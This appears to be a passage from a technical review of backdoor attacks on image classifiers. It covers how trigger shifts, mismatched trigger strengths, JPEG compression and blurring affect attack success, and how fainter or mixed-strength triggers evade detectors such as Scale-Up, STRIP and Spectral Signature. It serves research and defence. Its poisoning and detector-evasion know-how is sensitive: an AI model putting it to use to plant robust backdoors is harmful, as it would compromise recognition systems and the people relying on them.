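Changing the sharpness had almost no effect. Pasquini and Böhme speculate that the network's convolutional layers neutralise the change, because both sharpening and convolutional layers apply linear filters. But the network's weights are fixed by this stage, so it can't adjust them to undo a filter it didn't encounter in training. The size of the pattern may be a simpler explanation. The sharpness control in Pillow, the library they used, works on each pixel and its immediate neighbours, so it alters fine edges but leaves the broad areas of a 60-pixel square mostly unchanged.

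### Peaks at every eighth pixel

The attack success rate (ASR) peaked with the trigger in its original position and, unexpectedly, again whenever the trigger was shifted by a multiple of eight pixels. This held for horizontal, vertical and diagonal shifts.

Pasquini and Böhme suggest that JPEG could be responsible. The format divides an image into blocks of 8×8 pixels and compresses each one separately. In its original position, the square's top-left corner is one pixel right of a block corner and one pixel below it. A shift of eight pixels preserves this alignment, so the block boundaries cut the pattern in the same places and compression distorts it in much the same way. A shift of three pixels moves the cuts and changes the distortion. If the network learned the trigger with the distortion included, it should respond best when the alignment matches the original.

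Their own control runs cast doubt on this explanation. They repeated the experiments without the final JPEG step. The table gives the ASR with JPEG minus the ASR without it, in percentage points.

| Shift | Average difference | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | −0.44 | −1.02 | 0.00 |
| Vertical | −0.53 | −1.10 | −0.03 |
| Diagonal | −0.64 | −1.86 | +0.15 |

If the final JPEG step caused the peaks, leaving it out should flatten them. For horizontal and vertical shifts, the differences between runs with and without this step vary by only about one point, so it can account for at most about one point of a peak's height. For diagonal shifts, the limit is about two points. JPEG could still have affected the peaks in other ways, because the photographs were already JPEG files before the trigger was added.

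Another possible explanation is the network's structure. *CLEANN* lists five max-pooling layers for VGG-Face. Each one shrinks its input by keeping only the largest value from every small group of neighbours. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) illustrates a side effect of this with the row 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Keeping the larger number of each pair gives 1, 3, 5. If the row moves by one place, the pairs change and the result is 2, 4, 6, a different set of numbers. If it moves by two places, the result is 3, 5, 7, which is the original result moved along by one.

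After one such layer, only shifts by an even number of pixels leave the pattern intact. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) measured this effect in VGG, the family of networks to which VGG-Face belongs, and found that the required step doubles with every pooling layer, from two pixels after the first to four after the second and eight after the third. A trigger that moves by eight pixels therefore produces nearly the same pattern in the first three stages of the network, but in a different place.

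If pooling caused the peaks at multiples of eight, there should also be weaker peaks at multiples of four and stronger ones at multiples of 16. There is no reason to expect either if JPEG compression was the cause. Pasquini and Böhme mention only multiples of eight and did not test the effect of pooling. Repeating the shifts with photographs that had never been compressed, or on a network with a different pooling step, would help decide between the two explanations.

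JPEG compression did little to protect the model, lowering the attack success rate of the undistorted trigger by 0.68 points. Across all 18 distortions at every strength, its effect ranged from a loss of 1.86 points to a gain of 0.49. These figures apply only to a large square trigger at a single JPEG quality setting.

### A printed trigger in front of a webcam

Pasquini and Böhme also printed the square, mounted it on a rigid backing with a handle and asked eight volunteers to hold it next to their faces. The volunteers sat in different places under different lighting. A webcam first photographed each person without the trigger, and the researchers added a digital square to the picture. A red frame on the screen then showed the volunteer where to hold the printed square, so that every digital image had a physical counterpart with the trigger shifted, rotated or resized in the same way.

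The attack success rate was similar for the printed and digital triggers, but the model was generally less confident about the printed ones. This gap in confidence varied from person to person. For one volunteer, it was present even with the trigger in its original position, while for another it appeared only when the distortion reached a medium strength.

These conditions favoured the attacker. The model had not been trained on the volunteers' faces, but the same was true of the people in the 1,000 photographs on which the undistorted trigger almost always worked. The volunteers could also see themselves on the screen and adjust the trigger until it fitted the frame, which an attacker walking past a security camera could not do.

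### Distorting the trigger alone

The study's main limitation is that Pasquini and Böhme distorted the trigger before they placed it in the photograph. They contrast this with research on digital watermarks, which are marks embedded in an image to identify it. Watermark researchers usually distort the whole image after embedding the mark. Ordinary preprocessing also distorts the whole image with the trigger already in it. In the study, only the JPEG step and the webcam changed the trigger and the face together.

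The difference affects how far the curves apply to a real upload. A crop that shifts the trigger by ten pixels shifts the face too, but in the experiments only the square moved. Shrinking a photograph shrinks the trigger, which should lower the ASR, but it also shrinks the face, and this model tends to assign small faces to the target. The two effects could partly cancel out. Brightening a whole photograph preserves more of the difference between the trigger and its surroundings than brightening the trigger alone.

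The experiments also left out a step in face recognition. A deployed system usually first finds the face in the picture, crops the image around it and rotates it into a standard position. The crop could cut off an edge of a square held beside the face, and if the attacker tilted their head, the rotation would tilt the square even if they held it straight.

Pasquini and Böhme leave open how much an attacker could gain by distorting the trigger during poisoning. *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* (2021) applies this idea to face recognition. At every training step, its method varies the distance, viewing angle, rotation and brightness of all the poisoned images and adds random noise. These changes resemble the random flips and shrinking used on CIFAR-10, but they imitate what happens in front of a camera, such as an attacker moving their head. They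 also apply to the whole photograph, so the face and the trigger change together.

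## Triggers learned at one strength and met at another

Blurring, compression and shrinking often leave a trigger in place but make it fainter or smaller. Pasquini and Böhme worked with models that already had backdoors, so they could vary the trigger's strength in testing but not in training. Lin and colleagues varied both. For each trigger, they trained a separate model at each of several strengths, then tested every model at every strength.

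They tested seven attacks with 13 triggers on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CelebA. They sorted CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, into eight classes by attributes such as smiling. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and mainly ResNet-18 for the rest, and usually poisoned 5% of the training images, or 10% on CelebA. They present their study as the first systematic one on this question, though Shokri Kalisa (2023) had already examined mismatched trigger strengths in a thesis on federated learning, in which many contributors train one model without sharing their data.

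### How to measure a trigger's strength

Strength here means how much the trigger changes the original image. The setting that controls it depends on the trigger.

| Measure | What changes | Triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | α in the blending formula | White square; cartoon or noise overlay |
| Size | Area of the patch, set through its width | Three small pictures |
| Amplitude | Height of a wave added to the pixel values | Faint stripes |
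| Distortion | Distance between the altered image and the original | Warping, reduced colour depth, compression artefacts |
| Interpolation | Position between the original and a fully filtered version | Three photo filters |

These scales are not comparable. An opacity of 0.3 was the highest setting for the overlays, which cover the whole image, but one of the lowest for the small white square. Lin and colleagues leave finding a common measure to future work.

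### Two models on MNIST

The clearest example is a white 3×3-pixel square in the bottom right corner of MNIST digits. In the full grid of results, each row is a model trained with the trigger at one opacity, and each column is the trigger's opacity at test time. The table shows parts of two rows as columns. An ASR near 10% means the trigger has no effect.

| Opacity in use | ASR, trained at opacity 0.2 | ASR, trained at opacity 1.0 |
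|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63.6% | 9.8% |
| 0.2 | 93.5% | 10.0% |
| 0.3 | 96.1% | 12.0% |
| 0.4 | 97.2% | 37.2% |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 76.8% |
| 0.6 | 97.9% | 93.5% |
| 0.7 | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| 1.0 | 97.8% | 99.9% |

The model trained on the faint square has an even higher ASR when the square is solid. With the model trained on the solid square, the attack still works after some fading, but its ASR drops sharply between opacities of 0.6 and 0.3. At opacity 0.4, the attack mostly fails, even though the square has a brightness of about 102 out of 255 on a black background and a person would still see it clearly.

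Lin and colleagues call the first result generalisation and the second overfitting, the usual term for when a model learns its training examples too narrowly. Training on the faint square lowers ASR by about two points at full opacity but raises it by more than 80 points at opacity 0.2.

A backdoor works poorly if its trigger is too faint during training. When the trigger was tested at an opacity of 0.5, the attack success rate (ASR) was 24.7% for a model trained at 0.1 and 97.5% for one trained at 0.2. It stayed around 99% for training opacities from 0.3 to 0.6, then fell to 76.8% at 1.0.

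### Why a strong training trigger can leave a weak backdoor

Suppose a simplified classifier multiplies the trigger's strength by one learned weight and chooses the target class when the result reaches 1. If the training trigger has a strength of 1, a weight of 1 is enough, and a larger one brings little benefit in training. If the training trigger has a strength of 0.2, the weight has to reach 5. The model trained on the stronger trigger gives a trigger of strength 0.2 a score of only 0.2, so the attack fails. The model trained on the weaker trigger gives a trigger of strength 1 a score of 5, far above the threshold.

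Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, prove a version of this for linear classifiers that separate two overlapping clouds of data points. They assume that the trigger is almost unrelated to the features that distinguish the two classes. For one standard loss, the average weight that the classifier places on the trigger is approximately

w(s) = As / (B + Cs²)

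Here s is the trigger's strength in training, and A, B and C are positive numbers that do not depend on s. When s is small, the weight rises with s, because a very faint trigger would need a large weight to change the answer and training penalises large weights. When s is large, the squared term dominates and the weight falls roughly in proportion to 1/s, as in the simplified classifier. The weight is largest at s = √(B/C).

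C grows with the share of poisoned images but B does not, so more poisoning moves the peak towards fainter triggers. Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results fit this prediction. With 5% of the images poisoned at opacity 0.2, even a solid square had an ASR of only 25.9%, but with 10% poisoned, its ASR was 97.2%.

Flynn and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-10 classes with a 2×2-pixel trigger and averaged the results over 25 runs. The ASR again rose and then fell as the training trigger became stronger, so the effect is not limited to linear classifiers. Clean accuracy increased with the trigger's strength, because strongly marked images are easy to fit and interfere less with learning the ordinary ones. Lin and colleagues found the same, though poisoning never reduced clean accuracy by more than 2% in their experiments.

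Measurements inside the networks also fit the account. Lin and colleagues identified the neurons involved in the backdoor and measured their responses to triggered and clean images. The two sets of responses were easier to tell apart when the trigger was stronger when the backdoor was used, but harder when it had been stronger in training.

### Other triggers, and some exceptions

The next table compares a full setting with half that setting for five triggers on CIFAR-10. The last column matters most for preprocessing.

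| Trigger and settings | Trained and tested at half | Trained at half, tested at full | Trained at full, tested at half |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square, opacity 0.5 and 1.0 | 99.9% | 100% | 46.5% |
| Picture of a bomb, 5 and 10 pixels wide | 79.3% | 84.6% | 16.4% |
| Noise overlay, opacity 0.15 and 0.3 | 98.8% | 100% | 15.6% |
| Stripes, amplitude 10 and 20 | 66.3% | 96.5% | 19.8% |
| Warping, strength 1.0 and 2.0 | 95.5% | 100% | 65.3% |

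All five lose more when the trigger weakens than when it strengthens, but how much they lose varies widely. The noise overlay works almost perfectly at half strength if the model learned it at that strength, but hardly at all if the model learned it at full strength. A faded trigger can therefore have a low ASR even when the remaining signal is strong enough for a network to detect.

Small patches are the main exception to the rule that triggers stronger than those used in training still work. On CelebA, a model trained with a bomb patch 8 pixels wide had an attack success rate of 99.8% at that size, but only 34.1% when the patch was 24 pixels wide, close to the level with no effective trigger. Lin and colleagues explain that a small patch and a much larger version of it may have little in common where they overlap. A white ring that was 8 pixels wide in training failed at only 12 pixels,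 perhaps because the larger ring leaves the middle empty.

The effect of changing a trigger's opacity also depends on the network. When Lin and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B0, a compact image network, on a white square at opacity 0.2, the ASR was 99.3% at the same opacity but 62.0% at full opacity. SimpleViT, a much larger network of a different design, still had an ASR of 70.2% when trained on the trigger at full opacity and tested at 0.2.

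Individual figures in these grids can be unreliable, even though they are reported to a decimal place. Lin and colleagues report two CIFAR-10 results for what appears to be the same setting, in which 10% of the training images carried a 3-pixel-wide picture of a Pokémon character and the test images carried a 10-pixel-wide version. The ASR was 91.7% in one result and 17.8% in the other. They acknowledge that results for weak triggers fluctuate because training is unstable. The overall asymmetry is much better supported than any single figure because it recurs across triggers, datasets and networks.

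### Mixing strengths in training

An attacker can train a model on both faint and solid triggers. Lin and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with white squares, giving half the poisoned images one opacity and the other half an opacity of 0.1. They tested each model at ten opacities from 0.1 to 1.0. For every model in the table, the attack worked least well at a test opacity of 0.1.

| Training opacities | Worst-case ASR | Average ASR |
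|---|---|---|
| 0.1 only | 11.6% | 13.6% |
| 0.7 only | 10.6% | 71.8% |
| 1.0 only | 10.3% | 59.0% |
| 0.7 and 0.1 | 92.8% | 99.1% |
| 1.0 and 0.1 | 67.0% | 92.8% |

In their abstract, Lin and colleagues report that the mixture of 1.0 and 0.1 raised the worst-case ASR from 10.61% to 92.77%. In their detailed results, however, that mixture reached 66.98%, and the mixture of 0.7 and 0.1 reached 92.77%. Both are large improvements over 10.61%.

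The faint squares alone did not create a working backdoor, even when all the poisoned images carried them. Adding solid squares made the faint ones effective, although only half as many images carried the faint version. One likely reason is that the network easily learns from the solid squares where the pattern is and which label goes with it, and the faint examples then further increase the weight it gives that pattern.

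Training on a mix of trigger opacities only works if the stronger trigger is easy enough to learn. Mixing opacities of 0.2 and 0.1 produced an attack success rate of at most 40.1%, whereas training at 0.2 alone reached 97.5%.

Attackers who only supply data can use this method because they choose the opacities before handing over the images, but training on random flips and shrinks works best when the attacker controls training.

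### When a fainter trigger helps the attacker

A mismatch can also make an attack harder to detect. Scale-Up is a defence that multiplies an image's pixel values and checks whether the model's answer stays the same, which happens more often when a trigger determines the answer. Lin and colleagues measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it gives a random triggered image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

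When a model trained on a solid white square was shown the same square at an opacity of 0.7 instead of 1.0, the attack success rate (ASR) only fell from 99.65% to 91.62%. Detection suffered more, with AUC falling from 0.96 to 0.62 for Scale-Up and from 0.99 to 0.80 for STRIP. The fainter trigger presumably still determines the model's answer, but by a smaller margin, so changes to the image overturn that answer more easily. Mild fading by ordinary preprocessing could therefore hide an attack from these detectors without stopping it.

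The opposite mismatch, a faint trigger in training and a stronger one in use, helps the attacker evade defences that search the training data. Spectral Signature, which looks for unusual groups of training images, found 98.6% of the poisoned images when the trigger square had an opacity of 0.9. It found only 12.8% when the opacity was 0.4, and using a solid square against the model trained on those fainter triggers still gave an attack success rate of 96.5%.

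However, defences that reconstruct a trigger from the finished model found backdoors more easily when the training triggers were fainter. Based on its average scores, one such defence, FeatureRE, flagged the models trained on squares with an opacity of 0.5 or lower but missed those trained at 0.6 or higher. This may be because a backdoor that responds to a wide range of trigger strengths gives the defence more patterns to find.

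### Blur, compression and real objects

Lin and colleagues did not test how compression, blurring or resizing affects their triggers. We can only infer that fading a trigger through blur or compression should disrupt the backdoor most when the model learned only strong triggers.

Suppose an attacker uploads a photograph with the noise overlay at opacity 0.3, and a blur replaces each pixel with the average of the 3×3 square around it. If the noise varies independently from pixel to pixel, averaging nine values cuts its contrast to a third, as if the opacity were 0.1. At that opacity, the CIFAR-10 model trained at 0.3 had an ASR of 10.7%, and the model trained at 0.1 had an ASR of 88.3%. The second model's ASR on blurred images would probably be lower than 88.3%, because blurring also changes the noise pattern by making neighbouring pixels more alike.

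A mismatch harms the attack when the trigger is weaker in use than in training, as happens when a website re-encodes only the images given to the trained model. If only the training images lose detail, the trigger is stronger in use than in training, which may do the attack little harm as long as the model can still learn the pattern.

The study's closest test to preprocessing used Februus, a defence that removes suspicious parts of an image and fills them in. For a flower-shaped trigger that the model had learned at full opacity, Februus was least reliable when the trigger appeared at an opacity of around 0.5. At that opacity, the attack success rate and the accuracy on the cleaned images were both about 50%.

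Lin and colleagues also tested their attacks with a camera, using stickers of different sizes at different distances and translucent pink plastic sheets of different opacities. The models had learned only digital triggers. The attacks succeeded when the physical trigger was larger or more opaque than the training trigger and failed when it was smaller or fainter. The paper gives example photographs but no success rates, so the evidence supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

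Changing one setting at a time also leaves out much of what preprocessing does. Lowering a square's opacity fades all its pixels equally and keeps its edges sharp, whereas a blur mostly affects the edges. JPEG compression discards only some spatial frequencies. In *Lilith*, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism that the study varies preset dimensions of a single trigger, so it doesn't show whether a backdoor would respond to a different pattern.

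One of Lin and colleagues' experiments varied both the trigger's opacity and its size. They compared a model trained only on a solid 10-pixel-wide Pokémon picture with one trained on a mixture of that picture, a much fainter version, and a solid version only three pixels wide.

| Trigger in use | ASR, trained on one version | ASR, trained on three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Full width and opacity | 100% | 100% |
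| Half width | 32.8% | 98.1% |
| Half opacity | 18.2% | 56.9% |
| Half width and half opacity | 11.1% | 39.7% |

The mixture contained small triggers and faint triggers, but none that were both. It made up for almost all of the loss when the trigger only shrank, but for much less of it when the trigger also faded. Resizing can both shrink a finely detailed trigger and reduce its contrast, so an attacker who prepares for each change separately may not be ready for both at once.

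## Fine-grained triggers under JPEG compression

How much JPEG compression weakens a trigger depends on the trigger's spatial frequencies. The finest possible trigger is a checkerboard of alternating, slightly lighter and darker pixels. A backdoor built on this pattern needs very few poisoned images, but moderate compression stops the backdoor from working.

### How JPEG stores an image

The encoder first converts red, green and blue values into one channel for brightness, called luminance, and two for colour. It usually halves the width and height of the colour channels, because people see fine detail in colour less clearly than in brightness. A pattern that alternates between two equally bright colours loses much of its contrast at this step. The step doesn't weaken a grey pattern, which changes red, green and blue by the same amount and so leaves the colour channels unchanged.

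The encoder then divides each channel into blocks of 8×8 pixels and subtracts 128 from every value, so that mid-grey becomes zero. It applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each block, which turns the 64 pixel values into 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern:

F(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ f(x, y) cos[(2x + 1)uπ/16] cos[(2y + 1)vπ/16]

The sum runs over all 64 pixels. The value of the pixel in column x and row y is f(x, y), and u and v are the horizontal and vertical frequencies. All four indices run from 0 to 7. C is 1/√2 when the frequency is 0, and 1 otherwise. F(0, 0) depends only on the block's average brightness, while F(7, 7) measures the finest alternation in both directions.

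Most of the loss comes from the next step, in which the encoder divides each coefficient by a number from a table and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. An annex to the JPEG standard, CCITT's *Examples and guidelines* (1992), gives a sample table for luminance, based on experiments with human vision. Its divisors range from 10 at a low frequency to 121 at a high one, and the divisor for the highest frequency is 99.

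Encoders can use other tables, but much software treats this one as quality 50 and scales it for other settings. The divisors are about half as large at quality 75 and a fifth as large at quality 90. According to CCITT, halving them usually makes the decompressed image nearly indistinguishable from the original.

To open the file, a decoder multiplies each stored number by its divisor and reverses the transform. It can't recover what the rounding removed, so a coefficient stored as zero stays zero.

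### A faint checkerboard in one block

Suppose a mid-grey block contains a faint checkerboard, with pixels that alternate between 131 and 125. After the encoder subtracts 128, the values alternate between +3 and −3. In F(7, 7), the cosines change sign from pixel to pixel just as the pattern does, so all 64 terms add up instead of cancelling. The sum along one direction is about 5.126, which gives

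F(7, 7) = ¼ × 3 × 5.126² ≈ 19.7

This is the block's largest coefficient, and the next largest is only 6.9. The table shows what happens to it at three quality settings.

| Quality | Divisor | Result before rounding | Stored number | Decoded coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 50 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 20 | 0.99 | 1 | 20 |

The other coefficients round to zero at all three settings. At qualities 50 and 75, the block therefore decodes to a flat grey without the pattern.

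At quality 90, the pattern survives but changes shape. The original pixels all differed from mid-grey by three levels. After compression, they differ by almost five levels in the middle of the block and by almost nothing at the corners. This distortion repeats every eight pixels across the image. Pasquini and Böhme suggested this kind of JPEG effect as a cause of the peaks they found.

A real photograph adds its own detail to the coefficient before rounding. If the texture in a block adds 6 to the 19.7, the total of 25.7 rounds to 1 at quality 75. The pattern can therefore disappear from most of a photograph but remain in a few textured blocks.

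A coarser checkerboard with squares two pixels wide survives compression better. At the same strength of ±3, its largest coefficient is only about 14.2, but that coefficient lies at a middle frequency, where the divisor is 29 at quality 50 and 15 at quality 75. The coefficient rounds to zero at quality 50 but to 1 at quality 75, a setting that erases the finer pattern.

### High-frequency traces in ordinary triggers

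Studying triggers by their spatial frequencies goes back to Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*. They compared the average DCT of clean images with that of images carrying eight kinds of trigger, including a white square, a watermark, a blended cartoon and nearly invisible noise. In clean images, most of the signal is at low frequencies because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. All the triggers they examined added strong high-frequency traces, which appeared on four datasets.

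Triggers contain high-frequency detail for different reasons. A small patch has sharp edges, which take many high-frequency waves to build. A blended picture is unrelated to the photograph beneath it, so neighbouring pixels differ more than usual. Invisible noise consists of fine detail. One trigger was a facial expression produced by an image generator, and such generators leave high-frequency traces when they enlarge an image internally.

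A trigger can leave high-frequency traces in an image without depending on them to work. The yellow square on the stop sign, for example, has sharp edges, but most of it is a uniform area that JPEG preserves well.

Zeng and colleagues used the traces to build a detector. They trained a small network on the DCTs of clean images and of images they had altered with random blocks, noise, shadows and blends. The training images contained none of the triggers used in the tests. On average, the detector found 98.5% of triggered images. On CIFAR-10, it found 90.5% to 100%, depending on the trigger, while a detector trained on pixel values found 0% to 72%.

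The average leaves out false alarms. Half the test images were clean, so the false-alarm rate can be calculated from the reported accuracy and detection rate. It was about 2% on CIFAR-10 and 12% on German traffic signs. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 and applied to the traffic signs would have flagged about 63% of the clean images. After further training on 200 images from the new dataset, the rate fell to about 17%, but the detector then found fewer than half of the images with the blended cartoon.

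The detector was not tested on images compressed after the attacker added the trigger. Compression could make a solid patch harder to detect, since it discards some of the high-frequency traces but leaves most of the patch in place.

Blurring an existing trigger to avoid detection worked poorly when Zeng and colleagues tried it with random patches and natural pictures. Five blurred triggers had an average attack success rate of 75.54% on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy was 76.29%, compared with 85.50% for a model trained on clean data.

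Searching for a smooth trigger worked better. The method repeatedly adjusts a pattern to push an existing classifier towards one class, blurring the pattern after every adjustment. The resulting trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.25%, with an accuracy of 84.54% on clean images. On traffic signs, the original detector found only 55.31% of the images that carried such a trigger.

The comparison shows that a trigger can work without fine detail, which matters for compression even though these researchers wanted to avoid detection. It doesn't show that smoothness weakened the blurred triggers, because those were arbitrary pictures, whereas the method fitted the searched trigger to a classifier trained on the same data and chose a target class that suited it.

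### Why fine patterns stand out

Attackers also have a reason to choose the finest detail available. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the best trigger for a clean-label attack, in which a poisoned photograph of an aeroplane is still labelled "aeroplane". This setting is hard for an attacker because the network can learn the label from the aeroplane and ignore the trigger. They reasoned that the trigger should stand out as much as possible from the natural variation between images.

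To measure this, they compare clean images with the same images after adding the trigger. Any weighted sum of an image's pixels has an average and a spread over many images. Adding the same pattern to every image shifts the average but leaves the spread unchanged. The measure is the square of the shift divided by the variances of the clean and triggered sums added together, using the weights that make this ratio largest. It works out as

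separation = (α²/2) · δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

Here δ is the trigger pattern, written as a list of values between −1 and 1, and δᵀ is the same list as a row. α is the trigger's strength in grey levels here, not an opacity. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each pixel varies across natural images and how closely pixels vary together. The formula uses its inverse, Σ⁻¹, so a pattern scores highly if natural images vary little in the same way.

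Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 2,500 across many photographs and a covariance of 2,400, so they nearly always become lighter or darker together. The variance is then 4,900 in the direction where they change together and 100 in the direction where they change oppositely. A trigger of strength 10 can shift the pixels along either direction.

| Trigger | δ | Separation |
|---|---|---|
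| Both pixels lighter | (1, 1) | 50 × 2/4,900 ≈ 0.02 |
| One lighter, one darker | (1, −1) | 50 × 2/100 = 1.00 |

Each pixel changes by ten levels in both cases, but the alternating trigger scores 49 times higher. Photographs often contain two neighbouring pixels that are both slightly lighter than average, but rarely a regular alternation of lighter and darker pixels.

Fine-grained triggers are fragile under JPEG compression because JPEG saves space by storing high frequencies coarsely. Natural images contain little at those frequencies, and people hardly notice the loss. An attacker who looks for a pattern that is rare in photographs and hard to see therefore ends up using the frequencies where compression discards the most information.

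Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker has no images from which to estimate Σ. They replace Σ⁻¹ with a simple model in which neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and they use the same pattern for red, green and blue. The score to maximise becomes

λ Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β Σ gᵢ²

The first sum runs over all pairs of pixels that touch horizontally or vertically, and the second over all pixels. The g values are the pattern's brightness changes, between −1 and 1, and λ and β are positive constants. A pair contributes most when one value is 1 and the other is −1. Every pair in a checkerboard has these values, so a checkerboard has the highest possible score whatever the values of λ and β.

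### What 20 poisoned images can do

On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues added the checkerboard to 20 of the 50,000 training images, at a strength of ±10 grey levels. The ASR was 95.72%, and clean accuracy was about the same as for a model trained on clean data. The same pattern had an ASR of at most 5.20% on clean models, so the poisoned images caused nearly all the effect. With a single poisoned image, the ASR was 74.41%.

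The formula predicts the best pattern but is a poor guide to the others. The table compares five patterns of equal strength, each added to 20 images. Each pattern's shape determines its value in the middle column, which in turn determines its score.

| Pattern | Neighbouring pairs that differ | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random light and dark pixels | About half | 4.15% |
| Checkerboard, 2-pixel squares | About half | 33.93% |
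| Horizontal stripes, 1 pixel wide | Half | 58.44% |
| Vertical stripes, 1 pixel wide | Half | 84.01% |
| Checkerboard, 1-pixel squares | All | 95.72% |

The top four patterns have nearly the same score, but their ASRs range from 4% to 84%. A pattern's regularity probably matters too. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so a repeating pattern produces the same response everywhere, while random pixels do not.

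A pattern can be statistically distinctive and still be hard for a network to learn. When Yang and colleagues estimated Σ from the CIFAR-10 images and let the pattern differ between red, green and blue, the ASR was 10.23%. Restricting the same estimate to grey patterns raised the ASR to 93.48%. Yet the best possible separation was at least as high without the restriction, because that search also included the grey patterns.

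Larger photographs required far more poisoning. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with images 224 pixels wide, reaching an ASR of 83.76% took 520 poisoned images at a strength of ±16, which is 0.4% of the dataset but 40% of the target class. Transformers, which don't rely mainly on small sliding filters, also learned the trigger less readily on CIFAR-10. With 20 poisoned images, two of them had ASRs of 35.77% and 50.23%.

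FREAK, a defence designed for high-frequency triggers like this one, detected only 49.05% of the triggered CIFAR-10 images and wrongly flagged 13.86% of the clean ones. On the ImageNet subset, it detected 30.08% of the triggered images. Yang and colleagues suggest that the trigger is too faint to produce the strong frequency anomaly that FREAK detects.

### JPEG and the coarser checkerboard

The next table shows the ASR under JPEG compression for checkerboard triggers with one-pixel and two-pixel squares. The trigger had the same strength in training and in use.

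| JPEG quality | CIFAR-10, 1-pixel | CIFAR-10, 2-pixel | ImageNet subset, 1-pixel | ImageNet subset, 2-pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.85% | 3.10% | 0.12% | 20.66% |
| 75 | 0.80% | 23.87% | 0.21% | 31.61% |
| 85 | 0.64% | 47.54% | 0.16% | 40.83% |
| 95 | 44.77% | 52.81% | 53.68% | 50.12% |

The one-pixel checkerboard trigger had an ASR below 1% at every JPEG quality from 50 to 85. On CIFAR-10, the ASR stayed below 1% even when the trigger was twice as strong at test time. Compression at quality 75 reduced clean accuracy only slightly on the larger photographs of the ImageNet subset, from 69.94% to 69.42%, but from 94.55% to 91.49% on CIFAR-10.

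The coarser checkerboard survived better, but it also had more poisoned images, 100 instead of 20 on CIFAR-10 and 650 (half the target class) instead of 520 on the ImageNet subset. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of coarser squares from that of more poisoning. Without compression and with 20 poisoned images each, the coarser pattern was much weaker, at 33.93% against 95.72% for the finer one. An attacker who chooses the coarser pattern gets a trigger that survives better but is somewhat harder for the model to learn.

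Yang and colleagues conclude that a coarser pattern restores much of the attack's effectiveness, but their highest figures also depend on strengthening the trigger at test time. On CIFAR-10, doubling its strength raised the coarser pattern's ASR from 23.87% to 94.64% at quality 75 and from 3.10% to 52.67% at quality 50. The trigger stays as faint as before in the poisoned training images, but it becomes easier to notice in the test images.

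### Removing the highest frequencies

In a separate test, they applied the DCT to each whole image, set a square of the highest-frequency coefficients to zero and reversed the transform. Unlike JPEG, this removes chosen frequencies completely, however strong they are, and leaves the rest unchanged. The results below are for the ImageNet subset, with the trigger strengthened from ±16 to ±24 in use. The second column shows the calculated amount of the one-pixel pattern's energy, the sum of its squared pixel changes, that remains after each removal.

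| Coefficients removed | 1-pixel pattern left | ASR, 1-pixel | ASR, 2-pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 34% | 86.34% | 87.69% |
| 4×4 | 19% | 39.56% | 84.57% |
| 8×8 | 10% | 5.60% | 83.51% |

Removing four of the 50,176 coefficients in each colour channel eliminates two thirds of the one-pixel pattern's energy. The rest remains because no single DCT wave is a perfect checkerboard. The waves fade towards the edges of the image, so other frequencies have to produce the alternation along the borders.

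The coarser checkerboard repeats every four pixels instead of every two, so its main frequency is near the middle of the range, which none of the removed squares reaches. Removing a 16×16 square still left this trigger's ASR at 82.01%.

At the original strength of ±16, the one-pixel pattern's ASR was 50.25%, 15.58% and 2.33% for the three squares in the table. The 86.34% figure therefore reflects both a stronger trigger and a mild filter.

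### Training, use or both

Yang and colleagues do not specify whether they compressed and filtered the training images, the test images or both. They describe the methods as preprocessing and ways to clean the input, which suggests use at test time, but their results suggest that the training images went through the same steps.

One sign is that the model still classified 88.41% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly after a filter replaced every pixel with the average of the 5×5 square around it. The images are only 32 pixels wide, so a network trained on sharp pictures would probably lose much more accuracy.

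The results for blurring support the same conclusion. Blurring a regular checkerboard only makes it fainter, so its remaining strength can be calculated from the filter's weights. The table lists these strengths alongside the measured ASRs for the ±10 trigger on CIFAR-10.

| Filter | Pattern after filtering | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | ±10 | 95.72% |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 0.5 | ±3.3 | 95.97% |
| 3×3 average | ±1.1 | 65.07% |
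| Gaussian blur, σ = 2 | ±0.8 | 0.85% |
| 5×5 average | ±0.4 | 1.18% |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 1 | ±0.1 | 0.67% |

σ measures the blur's width. All three Gaussian blurs used a 3×3 square, so a larger σ does not always weaken this pattern more.

The attack kept its full attack success rate when the pattern faded to a third of its strength, and it often worked when the pattern had faded to about one grey level. Lin and colleagues found that networks trained only on strong triggers tend to ignore much weaker ones. The attack's success with faint patterns is easier to explain if the network also trained on blurred images and learned the faint version.

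The separation formula supports this reading. If the same blur acts on all images in training and in use, it weakens natural fine detail in the same proportion as the trigger. The trigger then stands out as much as before, provided that the blur doesn't remove it completely and the computer stores the remaining differences accurately enough. Rounding to whole grey levels would explain why the attack fails once the trigger is weaker than one level.

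A fixed ±4 trigger without blur had an ASR of only 37.47%, even though it was slightly stronger than the blurred trigger at ±3.3. The images kept their natural detail at full strength, which made a faint trigger harder to pick out.

None of this establishes how the JPEG tests worked, though the paper presents them together with the blurring tests.

### What the block calculation does not explain

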